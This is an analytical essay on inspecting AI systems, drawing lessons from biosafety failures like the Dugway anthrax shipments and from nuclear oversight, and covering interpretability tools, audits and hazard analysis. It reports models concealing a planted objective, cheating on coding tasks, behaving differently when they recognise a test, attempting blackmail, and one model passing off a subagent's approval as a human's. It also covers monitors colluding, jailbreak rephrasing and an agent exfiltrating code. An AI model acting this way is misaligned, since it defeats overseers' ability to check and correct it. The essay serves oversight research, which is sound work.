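Registered laboratories accounted for 83 of the releases. The other 190 came from unregistered ones, such as hospital laboratories that open a patient's sample before anyone knows what is in it. The unregistered laboratories gave medical checks or treatment to 876 people after the releases, compared with 69 at registered laboratories. These figures show how often people are exposed to a dangerous organism without the right precautions because nobody has identified it yet. They don't show that registration prevents accidents, because far more laboratories are unregistered.

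### When partial knowledge is enough

Biosafety offers a reply to the sceptical argument that inspections need a mapped architecture. Laboratory inspectors need a map of the containment, but not of the microbes inside it. A microbe can leave a laboratory in the air, in waste, on a person or an animal, or in a package. Engineers can put a barrier across each route and test it without knowing much about the microbe. The filter test uses oil mist instead of microbes, but a filter that stops the mist will also stop airborne bacteria, whatever genes they carry.

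This seems right, and it is the best reason to think that inspectors could do useful work on a technology that nobody fully understands. But the hospital cases show that someone still has to recognise the hazard before anyone can put it behind the right barrier. The laboratory also needs a reliable list of escape routes, which biologists compiled partly from past infections. Unlike a microbe, an AI agent given a task might search for a route missing from the list, and containment failures at AI companies in 2026 have made this more than a theoretical worry.

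The tests also have to be able to reveal a failure. This is easiest for a filter or a door, where the result depends on physics. Partial knowledge is riskier when the safeguard is killing or weakening the organism, because the result then depends on biology.

### The anthrax shipments from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, supplied other laboratories with dead anthrax spores for research. Spores, the dormant form of the bacterium, are very hard to kill. Staff at Dugway exposed each batch to gamma radiation, tried to grow bacteria from a sample, and recorded the batch as inactivated if nothing grew. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), a private company told the CDC on 22 May 2015 that it had found live spores in a shipment from Dugway.

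GAO later put the total at 575 live shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world between 2004 and 2015. U.S. Forces Korea reported that when investigators retested 33 batches still in stock at Dugway, all recorded as dead, 17 of them grew.

A committee appointed by the Pentagon found no single root cause for the Defense Department's anthrax errors. The staff seemed to have followed their protocols correctly, according to Inside Defense, but the protocols had weaknesses in the radiation dose, the test for surviving spores and the precautions against contamination. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reports that the committee considered the failure to detect live spores after irradiation the crucial misstep.

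A simple calculation shows how a careful technician can miss survivors. Suppose ten spores in a vial survive the radiation, and she tests one-twentieth of the liquid. Each spore has a 95% chance of being in the part she leaves behind, so the chance that she misses all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Three in five such vials would pass. To catch 95% of them, she would have to use up more than a quarter of each vial. (The numbers are invented, but any test on a small sample has this weakness when survivors are few.)

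The operator's records at Davis-Besse were wrong, but a record at Dugway could accurately state that staff had irradiated a batch and seen no growth even though the batch was still alive. An inspector who compared the paperwork with the protocol would have found that they matched. A customer discovered the problem. An inspector could have done so only by asking what evidence showed that the protocol worked, or by testing a batch herself with a better method.

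The Army's investigation put more blame on the site's leadership. According to PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*, it faulted a former commander for actions that "perpetuated a complacent atmosphere" and for playing down earlier incidents. The two accounts are compatible, since staff can faithfully follow a bad protocol while their managers ignore signs that it is bad. Outside checks were also weak. Some of the Defense Department's high-risk laboratories had gone without regular inspections, and the department did not require anyone to confirm that corrected faults stayed corrected.

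Congress's auditors then reviewed the wider inspection regime and reported in 2016 that the Federal Select Agent Program knew of ten cases of incomplete inactivation between 2003 and 2015. The auditors found eleven more. The programme's reporting forms had not asked laboratories to identify such cases, so its staff had no reliable way to notice a pattern. The programme now requires a laboratory to validate its method of killing an organism and to confirm the result by testing for survivors.

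In a second review, in 2017, the auditors questioned the programme's independence, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run some of the laboratories it oversees. They also found that inspections might not target the riskiest activities, partly because the programme had never formally assessed which activities those were. Biosafety inspectors have a good test for each barrier, but without anything like the NRC's accident models, they have much less help in deciding which barrier matters most.

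### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy introduced *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), which Anthropic described as loosely modelled on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities that did not yet give users much practical help. ASL-3 covered models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later.

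As in biosafety, more dangerous models require stricter safeguards. The ASL-3 safeguards include security measures that make the model's parameters harder to steal, and restrictions on what users can get the model to do. Anthropic first applied them in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant *capability threshold*, the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards, though it had not established that it had. A biosafety committee might reasonably start at the higher level for an unfamiliar virus too.

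Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are harder for an outsider to check than biosafety levels. BSL-3 requires interlocked doors and inward airflow, and an inspector can confirm the airflow by watching which way smoke drifts. The ASL a model needs depends first on a judgement about what the model can do, and Anthropic sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and makes the decision. If its testers underestimate the model, an inspector could find every ASL-2 safeguard in order on a model that needed ASL-3.

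Assigning a biosafety level also begins with a judgement, which the scientist who wants to do the experiment helps to make. But a committee that assesses plague can draw on centuries of outbreaks, and the government decides which organisms go on the select agent list. Each new AI model is a hazard with no history of its own, and a company decides, under its own policy, which hazards to list.

The safeguards also differ in purpose, because a laboratory tries to keep plague inside, while an AI company sells access to its model. Security around the model's parameters resembles a laboratory's filter or locked door. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is closer to irradiating spores before shipping them. The company changes the model so that it can release it, then tests a sample of its behaviour to see whether the change worked. The lesson of Dugway, that a clean result may only mean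 the sample was too small or the test too weak, applies most directly to this second kind of safeguard.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 is built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from the company's models. The older policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not implement the required safeguards. The new one drops that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

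The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. This has some force when rules are voluntary, but a university with a broken ventilation system can't use the argument, because the Federal Select Agent Program holds every registered laboratory to the same regulations and can suspend any of them. The change also makes an inspector's job harder. Under the old policy, she could check whether the safeguards were in place and, if not, whether the work had stopped. Now she would also have to judge, without any instrument to measure it, how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic was.

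## Whether the system has been mapped

An inspector uses a map of a system to work out how a faulty part affects the whole. In a nuclear plant, that map is the licensing basis. It links each part to its function, so an inspector can report a cracked pipe as a loss of emergency cooling rather than only as a crack.

The map also has to stay accurate. *Configuration control* is the work of keeping a plant, its drawings and its licensing basis in agreement. Before technicians fit a different kind of valve, an engineer assesses in writing how the change affects the safety analysis and whether the regulator must approve it first. Someone then corrects the drawings. Leaving a fuel valve shut after a test is a lapse in configuration control, because the plant no longer matches its documents.

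### What developers know about a model

In some ways, AI developers have better records of a model than any operator has of a reactor. They have the code that trained the model, and they know how many layers it has, how each layer passes its results to the next, and the exact value of every parameter. Parameters don't corrode as the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor did, and two copies of a model can match exactly. An inspector with access to the server can therefore check that a company is running the same model its testers examined by computing a *hash* of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any digit does.

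But these records list the parts without their functions. An inspector could read one parameter's value as 0.0137, and no drawing would show her whether it helps the model conjugate French verbs, refuse requests for malware, or both. She couldn't tell whether the value is right or what would happen if it were 0.02. The developer couldn't tell her either, because nobody chose the number. A training program adjusted billions of parameters together, in small steps, until the model's output improved. A reactor's designers decide what a pump is for before anyone builds it, whereas researchers have to work out the functions of a model's parts after training.

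### Tracing a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this mapping. One of its most developed methods is circuit tracing, which researchers at Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

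A single neuron, one of the small units that do much of the model's computing, often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. This makes neurons hard to label, so to map the model, the researchers train a second network to imitate the neurons' output with different units, called *features*. The training penalises both errors in the imitation and having many features active at once, so only about a hundred features are active for each word or word fragment, out of 30 million in the version for Haiku. Researchers then read the passages of text that activate a feature and label it, for example as "Texas".

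Next, they put the features in place of the neurons, which gives a *replacement model*. To study one prompt, they add correction terms wherever the replacement departs from the original. They also copy the original's *attention patterns*, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. With these held fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of A on B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B.

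The influences on a feature add up to its input, so the researchers can trace an answer back, feature by feature, to the words of the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers discard the weak ones. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation.

In the example that Lindsey and colleagues use to introduce the method, Haiku completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to lead to Austin, and a shortcut alongside it. They had found this in the replacement model, so they tested it on Haiku itself. Haiku named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and answered "Sacramento" when they swapped the Texas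 features for California ones.

The researchers could name a part, state its function, and predict how interfering with it would change the output, which is the kind of knowledge an inspector needs.

### How much of the model the map covers

Coverage is still low. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest replacement for a small research model on prompts where the original had predicted the next word correctly but without high confidence. The two models chose the same word half the time. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku, and even those successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

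Some of the gaps are in places that matter for safety. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware in scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but almost everything on the map of the scrambled words consisted of correction terms, which nobody can interpret, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Attackers disguise their requests in similar ways, and an inspector would especially want to know whether such a refusal was robust. In another test, Haiku had to pick the year in which the Second World War ended from a list. The map showed that it answered "B" because something had marked B as correct, but not how it knew that 1945 was the right year. That step depended on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. (Later work has begun to break those down too.)

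The labels can also be wrong. Addition is an unusually easy case, because researchers can check a feature against every possible sum. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was specific to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They expect worse trouble with the dozens of slightly different features involved in refusals. A replacement model may also reach the same answer as the original by a different route. The researchers could predict the effects of a disturbance fairly well a few layers further on, but much less well many layers on. An outside company, Goodfire, repeated the exercise in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* and confirmed that the method finds real structure, but it also saw hints that different tools of this kind may divide up the same computation differently.

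An inspector can use a drawing that covers only a quarter of a plant's rooms if she knows which quarter. Circuit tracing is less convenient because each map covers only one prompt. The researchers had to draw a second map to compare the Dallas prompt with the Oakland one, and an inspector can't draw a map for every sentence a customer might type.

### An audit with a planted flaw

An inspector who suspects a particular kind of fault may not need a complete map of the system. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find a flaw that the researchers had deliberately put into a model.

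The flaw involved *reward models*, which are networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers wrote fictional documents about 52 biases reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. They trained a model on these documents, then trained it further to exploit most of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases they had left out of this second stage, so it had apparently acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

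Four teams who knew nothing about the hidden objective then had three days to investigate. Three had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies, as a customer would, and did not find it.

This is encouraging for inspection, because skilled people found a concealed flaw in a few days without a complete map. But it is weaker evidence for the value of mapping a model's insides, because the successful teams used several methods, including one related to the feature technique, prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and searches of the training data. The researchers had planted the flaw through documents, so anyone who could search the data might find them. A flaw that arose by accident might not be traceable to documents in this way. The result for customer-level access comes from a single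 team. Every team examined a flawed model, so the exercise could not show how often investigators would wrongly report a flaw in a model without one.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in July, has the strongest results since then. It introduced the *Jacobian lens*, a tool that lists the words a model is ready to output but may not have output.

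At each layer, a model holds an internal state, a long list of numbers that later layers read and update. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in the state at one layer would change the final state, from which the model picks its next word. They do this for the current position in the text and all later ones, and average the results over a thousand prompts. In symbols, the lens for layer ℓ is

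J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the state at that layer and h_final is the state at the end. The averaging separates what the model is generally disposed to say from what it happens to be saying in one context. Once they have J_ℓ, they can turn any internal state into a ranked list of words with little computation, so the method is cheap enough to run on large numbers of conversations.

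Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the model with the planted objective. They gave it ordinary prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?" or a request for a banana bread recipe, and looked at the 25 highest-ranked words just as each answer began. "Reward" or "bias" consistently appeared, even on prompts unrelated to either. In a version of the model trained without the planted objective, neither word appeared on any prompt. The logit lens, an older and simpler tool, showed neither word even in the model with the objective.

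This is impressive, but the researchers knew what the flaw was and counted the two words that pointed to it. Most of the other words on the list were innocuous, such as "assistant" and "chat". An inspector who didn't know the flaw would have had to decide that "reward" was suspicious.

They also examined a model that other researchers had trained in a way that led it to cheat on programming tasks. When they made it begin its reply to an ordinary coding request with the word "I", the lens ranked words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" near the top. It showed almost none of these words for a clean version of the model. Safety training weakened the signal but did not remove it. But the lens showed no such signal on questions unrelated to coding, so an inspector who tried only general conversation would have missed the flaw.

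The result closest to an inspector's finding concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model with no planted flaw. In a well-known test, the model acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down that day. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. But as it read the emails, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that it had recognised the situation as artificial. When the researchers removed the parts of its internal state linked to these and similar words, the share of runs in which it said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

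An inspector could use this to report that the original score of zero made the model look safer than it was, because the score depended partly on the model recognising a test. Like a report on a cracked pipe, hers would identify a part, its function and the effect of removing it, and the evidence would come from the real model rather than a replacement. She would still want to see the effect of removing an equal number of unrelated words, since any interference might change the model's behaviour a little.

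The lens can't show that a model has no hidden objectives. The words it identifies never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal state, beyond what random directions would explain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares what the lens identifies to a plan that someone can put into words, and the rest to the brain activity that adjusts their posture. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces mostly noise. It can also miss concepts that have no single-word name, and a bad habit that the model has practised often enough might bypass the part of its processing that the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring a model, which seems right.

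Outsiders have begun to try the method. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model. But for a closed model like Claude, the company that owns the parameters decides who can map it.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Even a complete map of a model might not show whether the model is safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model.

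Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model had no access to. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. They make the same point about biology. Most of the questions that a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a developer could be certain that its model wouldn't help him only by making it refuse to help bioengineers too. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context himself.

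They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked websites. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history, which may include hundreds of requests and gives it much more information than a single question. Safety engineers in older fields already work this way. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that these engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, such as the roads and speed limits a self-driving car is designed for. Much research on the most capable AI models instead looks for dangers that don't depend on any particular use.

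Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a developer should train its model to refuse to produce them.

In a 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe agrees with many of their points but rejects the general rule. He argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, so blanket statements in either direction don't help.

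There is a good reason to side with him when the danger comes from what a model can do. If a thief copies a model's parameters, or the developer publishes them, anyone with the file gets the model's abilities without the filters and account checks on the company's servers. The phishing argument also depends on a person supplying the malicious part. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning of AI that could automate a whole cyberattack, from researching the victim to hiding the evidence. A model that could do all of this would have the context that a model that only writes the email lacks, and anyone with its parameters would have most of what the attack requires.

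Biologists already classify organisms and lab work separately, using risk groups for organisms and biosafety levels for the room and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the organism alone doesn't determine the biosafety level. But a lab inspector still needs to know about the organism, and an AI inspector likewise needs some knowledge of the model's abilities as well as a map of the system around it.

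### Mapping the deployed system

The system around a model is much easier to map than the model itself. If a bank built an assistant that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds, an inspector would want a record of at least these parts.

| Part | What the map should record | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, identified by a hash | The AI developer |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every message | The full text and the date of each edit | The bank |
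| Tools | What each tool can read or alter, and with whose permission | The bank and the tool's supplier |
| Filters | What they block, and how strictly | The developer and the bank |
| Other AI agents | Which of them can give the assistant tasks or approve its actions | The bank, and sometimes the agents themselves |
| Downstream products | Which other services rely on the assistant | Other companies |

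People wrote or chose nearly all of these parts, which exist as files, settings and contracts, so a competent engineering team can map them. An inspector can then reason from the parts to the whole, as she would in a plant. For example, if the refund tool has no upper limit, she can report, without understanding the model's features or neurons, that a customer who fools the assistant could take a large sum.

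The map quickly goes out of date. The developer may put a new version of the model behind the same product name, the bank may edit the system prompt after a single complaint, and a supplier may give a tool new powers in a routine update. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the models and software and users change how they use them. Nuclear operators also change their plants, but they don't replace a reactor core overnight while the plant is supplying customers.

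AI agents can make the map wrong even when nobody has edited anything. A map might show that a person must approve any risky action before an agent takes it. Gurnee and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model had an agent working under it approve an action, then used this approval as if a human had given it. The approval step was still in place, but it no longer ensured that a person had approved the action. An inspector therefore needs records of what agents actually did as well as the map.

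Change control for such a system would start with a version number for every part and a log of every change. The company would also have to state which versions and conditions each audit finding covers. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding lapse automatically once its key assumptions no longer hold. They would review slow-moving matters, such as governance, occasionally but in depth, conduct a fresh review after each major release or serious incident, and automatically monitor settings that change fast. The bank would need the developer to warn it before replacing the model, and it would need the power to keep the old version while it ran its tests.

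The bank would also need to know which tests to run after a change, which is hard without a map of the model. When a nuclear operator replaces the motor of a cooling pump, engineers can use the plant's drawings to work out which systems depend on that pump and test only those. When a developer retrains a model to write better poetry, nobody can show from the parameters that its refusals of dangerous requests are unaffected. Strictly, the bank should repeat every safety test after every change to the model. That takes time and money, so companies will be tempted to call most updates minor, and an inspector who disagrees will have no equivalent of the plant's drawings to support the objection.

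## Whether the ways it can fail are known

The bank's map lists the parts of its refund assistant, but an inspector also has to know how those parts can fail. Engineers use a *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm, and its results largely determine what goes on the inspector's checklist. At Davis-Besse, the failure was on record but the inspectors at the plant hadn't learned of it, whereas nobody has yet recorded some of the failures of general-purpose AI.

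### Failure tables and fault trees

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts with a list of a system's parts and their purposes. Engineers take one part at a time, ask how it could fail, and trace the effect on the whole system. Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The result is a table. Here are three rows for the bank's assistant, with invented scores.

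| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Hard to detect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | Pays twice after a lost connection | The customer gets double the refund | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |
| Account lookup | Returns the wrong record | A stranger sees private data | 8 | 2 | 6 | 96 |
| Model | Approves a refund because of a false story | The bank pays money it doesn't owe | 6 | ? | ? | ? |

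The engineers can fill in the first two rows from experience with similar software. They have little basis for filling in the third, because its frequency depends on how many customers lie, how inventive they are, and which version of the model the bank is running at the time.

FMEA examines failures one at a time, so it can miss an accident that requires several of them together. A *fault tree* works backwards from the accident. The engineer writes the accident at the top, asks what could directly cause it, and repeats the question for each cause until she reaches failures whose probability she can estimate. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one is enough. She can use the finished tree to find the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the accident, and to calculate how likely the accident is. *Open Problems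 in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes fault trees alongside *event trees*, which run forwards from a first event, such as a loss of cooling water, through each safeguard that might work or fail. Nuclear analysts combine the two to estimate core damage frequency.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose three safeguards stand between a fraudster and a large refund. The bank's model has been through training that teaches it to refuse suspicious requests, a filter scans each email, and a monitor checks each refund before the money leaves. Each misses one fraud in 100. If they fail independently, the engineer multiplies at the AND gate, and all three miss

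1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 fraud in 1,000,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three at once, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. That cause alone lets through 1/10 × 1/100, or one fraud in 1,000. The other nine-tenths of the failures can still coincide by chance, but rarely:

0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001.

The bank loses money about a thousand times as often as the first calculation predicted. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce the losses. A safeguard that also fails one time in 100, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the rate to one in 100,000.

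In a nuclear plant, several failures might have a common cause, such as a fire, a bad batch of parts, or a technician who repeats one mistake on every pump. The tsunami at Fukushima flooded backup generators that were each meant to take over if another failed.

AI safeguards can also fail together for reasons specific to AI. The bank's filter and monitor may themselves be language models, perhaps adapted from the same base model as the assistant or trained on the same examples of fraud. If rephrasing a request in the past tense gets it past the assistant's safety training, the same rephrasing may well get it past a filter that learned from the same examples. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analyses a proposed set of controls in which one monitor is a second copy of the agent it watches, and notes that the two might collude. Gutfraind and Bier (2025),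 in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, suggest using several different kinds of filter, which should reduce the overlap in their weaknesses.

An inspector can measure part of the problem by sending the same 10,000 attacks through all three safeguards and counting how many get past all of them. She would expect none if the failures were independent, and about ten with the shared cause described above. But her count covers only the attacks she thought to include, and a disguise that nobody has invented yet could defeat all three safeguards.

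### Software was already difficult

Engineers estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of similar pumps, which corrode and wear out. Software does not wear out, and a program that mishandles a certain input has always done so and will do so whenever it receives that input. Its failure rate therefore depends on how people use it, and it can run for years without trouble and then fail repeatedly in a new setting.

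Nancy Leveson has long argued that software mostly contributes to accidents by doing what its requirements specify. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. Investigators thought it most likely that sensors in the legs registered a jolt as the legs unfolded during the descent, and that the software treated the jolt as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The software's written requirements left out an instruction to ignore such early signals. An engineer checking each part of the lander for ways it might break could easily have missed this problem, because no part broke.

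Adding a backup computer does not help if it runs the same program. Engineers therefore tried giving one specification to several teams, in the hope that different programmers would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment they published in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Failures in AI models trained on much the same text are probably no more independent than the failures in those programs.

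Nuclear regulators faced this problem when plant designers began to replace analogue controls with computers. The NRC had no agreed way to calculate how often safety software would fail. In 1993 it therefore told designers of new reactors to assume that a shared software fault disables the digital protection system during each accident in the safety analysis, and to show that the plant would still cope. If it would not, they had to add a different means of protection that was unlikely to have the same fault. They also had to give operators manual controls that did not depend on those computers. In 2023 the commissioners allowed applicants to use risk analysis to justify other solutions.

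The 1993 rule may be the most useful thing AI inspectors could borrow from this history, because they can apply it without knowing how a model fails. The bank would assume that one email fools every safeguard that contains a model, and then ask what still limits the loss. A daily cap on refunds, enforced by ordinary code, would limit it, and an inspector could test the cap in minutes. The rule helps much less when the harm lies in what the model tells someone, because no simple device can limit the damage from correct instructions for a weapon.

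### Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson's answer to accidents without a broken part is *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). It treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst needs a description of the system, including its people and their authority, and a list of the losses that those responsible want to prevent. She then takes four steps:

1. She lists the losses and the conditions that could lead to them, which STPA calls hazards.
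2. She draws a diagram of who or what can give orders to what, and what information comes back.
3. For every order, she asks whether it could be dangerous if it never came, if it came when it shouldn't, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon.
4. For each dangerous case, she works out how it could come about.

She ends with a set of safety requirements, each of which she can trace back to a loss.

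Mylius worked through these steps for an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might send confidential code outside the company. He took the scenario from an existing sketch of a safety case. His diagram covers the agent, the programs that watch it, a human reviewer and the staff who can shut it down. He listed six losses and 18 hazards, then took one loss and one hazard through the remaining steps.

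One of the orders is the staff's command to shut the agent down, and in the third step that command may come too late. In Mylius's account, the staff notice the agent's attempt to send the code, but managers want an urgent project finished and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them. Everyone agrees to watch the agent more closely instead of shutting it down, and the code leaves the company. In another scenario, the agent persuades the human reviewer to approve its work. This can happen only if the agent's arguments can reach the reviewer and the reviewer is open to persuasion.

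This analysis gives an inspector good questions, such as who may stop the agent when a senior manager objects. But Mylius did not try the method on a real company's system. He compared his results with the safety case sketch and found causes that it had left implicit, though the sketch was never meant to be complete. He also did not test whether competent people without STPA would have found the same causes, and he accepts that other systematic methods might. The most practical evidence he cites is about ordinary software at Google, where two engineers spent five months, part-time, on an STPA of an existing service. They found defects that, if discovered earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents.

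*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) made a similar choice of method, considering fault trees, FMEA and several related methods before settling on systems methods that include STPA. Its findings concerned lines of authority, feedback and day-to-day variation in how people run a system, which testing the model alone doesn't reveal. The paper presents the approach as an addition to model testing. STPA can't replace that testing because it treats the model as a closed box, so the analyst still has to guess what the model might do.

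### What general-purpose AI adds

A cooling pump has one job, but nobody can list the jobs that customers will give a general-purpose model. Gutfraind and Bier explain why this matters for probabilistic methods. In its standard form, the total risk is

R = Σ fᵢ cᵢ,

where fᵢ is how often harmful event *i* happens in a year and cᵢ is how much harm it does. The sum is only as good as the list of events. Gutfraind and Bier conclude that the method is impractical for systems built on language models, because these are too new and complex for anyone to complete the list or supply the frequencies.

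They think the problem is worst when an adversary adapts. A fire doesn't change in response to sprinklers, but a fraudster whose email fails can write another. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and he makes 200 different ones, his chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. This assumes the attempts are independent, and a fraudster who learns from his failures would do better. When the bank fixes one weakness, he moves to the next, so last year's frequencies may be a poor guide to this year's.

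In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues write that AI models, unlike power grids or even conventional programs, do not divide into parts with known failure rates. A model's behaviour comes from training, so there is no specification for deciding whether a given response is a fault. They compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. This comparison is exaggerated for most products today, because their parameters stay fixed until the developer changes them. It is more accurate for an agent that keeps notes, writes its own programs and can try several routes to a goal.

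A new version of a model can also be more dangerous because it is more capable. For example, an agent may be able to write working attack software when its previous version could not, which adds a failure mode. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to look for harm from what a system does well as well as from what it does badly, whereas a traditional FMEA concentrates on the latter. Frequent releases also leave little time to gain experience with each model. The NRC has overseen some reactors for more than 40 years, while a developer may withdraw a model after one year.

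Many of the ways general-purpose AI can fail are known. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) catalogued many of them, from flawed training data and misleading tests to deception and cyberattacks, and designed the catalogue for use as a checklist. An inspector could use it to check whether a company has an answer to each listed danger, and a company with no answer to a well-documented one would deserve a finding. But they warn that the list is not exhaustive, so a full set of answers would not show that the system is safe.

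### Attempts to put numbers on the risk

Wisakanto and colleagues have tried to keep the nuclear industry's discipline without its precision. Their method comes as a workbook. Assessors go through a list of an AI system's abilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could harm. For each entry they write scenarios that run from a first event to the damage, and estimate the probability of each step given the one before. In a simple misuse case,

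P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone does).

With invented values of 1/2, 1/100 and 1/20, the result is 1 in 4,000. The assessors place the scenario in one of nine broad bands of likelihood instead of reporting such a figure as exact. They also place it in one of six bands of severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. The workbook converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9 and prints a report card with the highest level for each group of entries.

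Keeping the highest level prevents a serious danger from being averaged away, but it also lets one pessimistic estimate determine the result. Specialists in high-risk industries reviewed the method and praised the way it breaks scenarios into steps and documents uncertainty. Their review checked whether the method is sensible but did not establish whether its results are right. When the paper appeared, the workbook was an early version that users had only begun to test. The method's designers accept that different assessors may reach different levels, and they name failures correlated across AI systems as the most pressing problem that methods like theirs have yet to solve.

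Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, proposed a broader procedure in 2025. A company would decide in advance how much risk it will accept, choose measurable signs of danger, and tie each sign to a safeguard that must reach a stated strength. In Wisakanto and colleagues' account of the procedure, a sudden jump in a model's ability to deceive would trigger a new assessment. The proposal is a design for risk management and does not by itself show how well the chosen signs track harm.

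SaferAI studied that question for cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by highly capable states. Each model estimates a year's expected loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Again with invented numbers, if 100 groups each made five attempts a year, one attempt in 50 succeeded, and each success cost $2 million, the expected loss would be $20 million. An AI tool that doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success would raise it to $80 million.

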